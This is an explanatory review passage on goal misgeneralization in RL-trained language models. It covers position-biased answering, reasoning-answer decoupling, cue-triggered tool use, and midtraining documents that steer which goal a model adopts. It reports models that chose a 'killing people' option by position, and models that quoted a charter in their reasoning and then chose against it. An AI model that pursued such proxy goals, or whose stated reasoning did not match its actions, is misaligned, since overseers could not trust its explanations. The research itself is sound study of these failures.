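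The ten models came from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and ranged from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They were trained with GRPO, which generates several responses to the same question and makes the ones with above-average reward more likely. Models earned reward for choosing the correct letter and for using the right format, but not for their reasoning. They first learned to give only a letter, then a letter followed by reasoning, and finally reasoning followed by a letter.

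The reward was correct on every question, and the biased set could not contain a counterexample to "choose A", so this is a clear case of complete correlation, much like CoinRun.

The test used 135 new questions with shuffled answers, so always choosing A would be right about a quarter of the time. After biased training, Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A 99% of the time and got 26% right. After training on shuffled answers, it chose A 33% of the time and got 67% right. Biased training also cut the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 82% to 31%. But the larger Qwen2.5 models stayed accurate, so complete correlation did not always lead to the wrong goal.

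GRPO may partly explain why. If a model already answers a question correctly every time, none of its responses has above-average reward, so that question doesn't train the model towards A. A strong model might therefore keep solving the problems because it had little left to learn. But this can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.1 8B was also good at the task and still collapsed. The early letter-only stage may have mattered too, since a model that can't write out its working would find it much easier to choose A than to solve the problem. Mishra and colleagues conclude only that a model's size doesn't determine how susceptible it is.

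### Right reasoning, wrong letter

Some models worked out the correct answer but still chose A. On a question about juice box prices, Qwen2.5 3B correctly calculated a difference of $2, which was option D, but selected A. Mishra and colleagues call this "reasoning-answer decoupling". They measured it with an automatic check for responses where the reasoning ended in the correct number but the model chose the wrong letter. They also used another language model to judge whether the reasoning supported the correct answer.

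For Qwen2.5 3B after biased training, the automatic check found decoupling in 19% of responses, while the judge found it in 66%. A model that always chose A would be wrong on only about 75% of the test questions, so the judge's figure would mean that most of its wrong choices followed correct reasoning. Given the gap between the two measures, the judge may have overcounted. Even so, the automatic check found no decoupling in the same model after training on shuffled answers.

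This differs from CoinRun, where the agent's internal state seemed not to represent the coin. Qwen2.5 3B still used the maths skills it had learned before the biased training, but its final choice often did not follow from the result. An observer could catch this failure by comparing the written reasoning with the chosen letter, whereas a CoinRun agent produces no written reasoning to check.

The preference for A also spread to other subjects. On 50 questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, biased training raised the average rate at which Qwen2.5 1.5B chose A from 27% to 77%. Mishra and colleagues then asked models to choose between earning money by killing people and earning it through honest work. The biased 1.5B model chose killing in 84% of 50 samples when that was option A and never when it was option B, so it was choosing by position rather than content. The test used a single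 prompt, and most of the larger models almost never chose the harmful option.

### Counterexamples that come late

Mishra and colleagues continued training the biased models for 200 steps on shuffled answers, where about three-quarters of the questions are counterexamples to "choose A". They didn't test an imperfect correlation, such as training on data where A is correct for 95% of questions.

This worked well for some models. In Qwen2.5 3B, the automatic check no longer found any decoupling, but in Qwen2.5 1.5B it still found 18% decoupling, down from 29%. Two of the three 1.5B runs still chose A on about 84% of the MMLU questions, compared with 24–32% when the same model had trained on shuffled answers from the start. The 1.5B model also still picked the killing option in 70% of samples when that option was A.

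One possible reason is that all the new training questions were about maths. The later training penalized choosing A on those questions, but it contained no counterexamples to the narrower proxy "solve maths problems, and choose A elsewhere", which would have earned full reward. Brown and Young's maze agents also kept earlier goals that later training did not penalize.

### Varying the share of counterexamples

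Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did vary the correlation in *Spurious Tool Use*. They used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 500 factual questions, which usually call for a web search, and 500 maths questions, which usually call for running Python code. They rewarded the model only for its final answer. In the main experiment, every factual question also included an irrelevant cue, such as an instruction to put the answer between certain tags.

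The intended behaviour is to search when the question requires it, and the proxy is to search when the cue appears. The researchers separated the two by adding the cue to maths questions at test time. They also trained models on data where some questions had the cue but no search. The table shows how much the cue raised the search rate, in percentage points, on two sets of maths questions.

| Training questions with the cue that break the pattern | DeepMath | GSM8K |
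|---|---|---|
| 0% | +21.7 | +9.5 |
| 10% | +12.1 | +9.0 |
| 20% | +11.7 | +8.4 |
| 30% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 40% | +1.4 | 0.0 |
| 50% | +2.1 | +0.7 |

The effect disappeared somewhere between 20% and 30% counterexamples, a much higher threshold than the 1–10% in the grid worlds. The two thresholds are not directly comparable, because the 20–30% is a share of the questions with the cue, not of all training questions. Each setting also had only one training run of 30 steps, so the exact threshold could easily change.

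The counterexamples were also weak, because a model can search for something irrelevant, ignore the results, and still solve a maths problem. The model searched on 40.1% of GSM8K questions with a different cue, which looked like a label from a web index, and on 0.9% without it. Its accuracy was only 1.4 points lower with the cue. Training would therefore have given the model little incentive to avoid those searches, just as it gave a mouse little incentive to avoid a short detour through the corner.

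Yang and colleagues addressed this by having another language model judge each use of a tool and subtracting 0.5 from the reward whenever it judged the use unnecessary. This almost eliminated the cue's effect, even when the cue had appeared only on factual questions. The original training had no counterexamples, but the new reward could turn some of the existing questions into counterexamples. The factual questions carried the cue, and the judge could penalize a search on any that a competent model could answer without one. The model might also have become less willing to search in general, which the results on maths questions can't rule out.

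### Does pretraining count?

On a strict reading, correlation is almost never complete for a language model, because its pretraining text includes multiple-choice questions whose answer is B and sums that people work out without asking what 6 is. But pretraining scores the model on how well it predicts text, not on whether it achieves the goal rewarded in a later stage. It is therefore more useful to sort each case by that later stage and treat pretraining as part of the model's inductive bias when the stage begins.

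Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence, in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, that the documents a model is trained on earlier can determine which of two goals it learns. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns crews to trading runs, either by following a charter or by choosing the cheapest crew. They first trained one copy of GLM-4.5-Air on documents describing dispatchers who followed the charter, another on documents describing dispatchers who maximized profit, and a third on unrelated text. They then trained all three copies on the same 8,192 example decisions, in which following the charter and maximizing profit always meant choosing the same crew.

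In some versions, 2% of the examples were replaced with ones where the two goals conflicted. The table shows how often each model chose the charter's crew in new situations where that crew wasn't the cheapest.

| Documents read earlier | No conflicting examples | 2% favour the charter | 2% favour profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| About the charter | 90% | 92% | 13% |
| Unrelated | 37% | 77% | 5% |
| About profit | 5% | 38% | 0% |

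In the first column, the decisions in the examples fit both goals equally well, so the documents determined which goal the model learned. The other columns show how few counterexamples it took to override the documents. About 164 examples were enough to reverse the preference of a model trained on 190 million tokens (pieces of words) about the charter. Afterwards, that model's answers to questions about the charter were about as accurate and as supportive of it as before.

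These were supervised examples that gave the correct decision, which is much more information than a reward provides, so the 2% figure is not a threshold for reinforcement learning. Most of the results also come from one training run per setting.

Baines and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning on the ambiguous decisions with a different model, Gemma 4 26B. When the model had to answer without reasoning first, reading about the charter made it follow the charter only 8 percentage points more often, and it still chose the cheapest crew more than half the time. Finding the cheapest crew takes one comparison, while following the charter takes several checks in a fixed order, so the training may have favoured the simpler goal. When the model could reason first, it often mentioned the charter, sometimes quoting it word for word, but then chose the cheapest crew.

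Later training can also weaken the influence of earlier documents even when it contains no examples that conflict with them. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) describes a model that behaved worse after training on documents about misaligned AI, but only in situations close to those in the documents. The effect tended to disappear after the model was trained to reason.

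Pretraining can also affect the result by giving a cue a meaning. When Yang and colleagues put code-like cues on the factual questions, the cues increased searches on maths problems by at most 3.5 points, compared with up to 39.2 points for cues associated with searching. The correlation was perfect in both cases, but the model had presumably already learned to associate code with something other than searching.

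A model's existing associations are worth testing before reward training, especially when nobody can inspect its pretraining data. In *Of Chains and Gains* (2026), a model that rated image quality was sensitive to irrelevant cues in its prompt even before reinforcement learning. Training made the model much more sensitive to the cues when they matched human ratings, and nearly removed the sensitivity when they were independent of the ratings.
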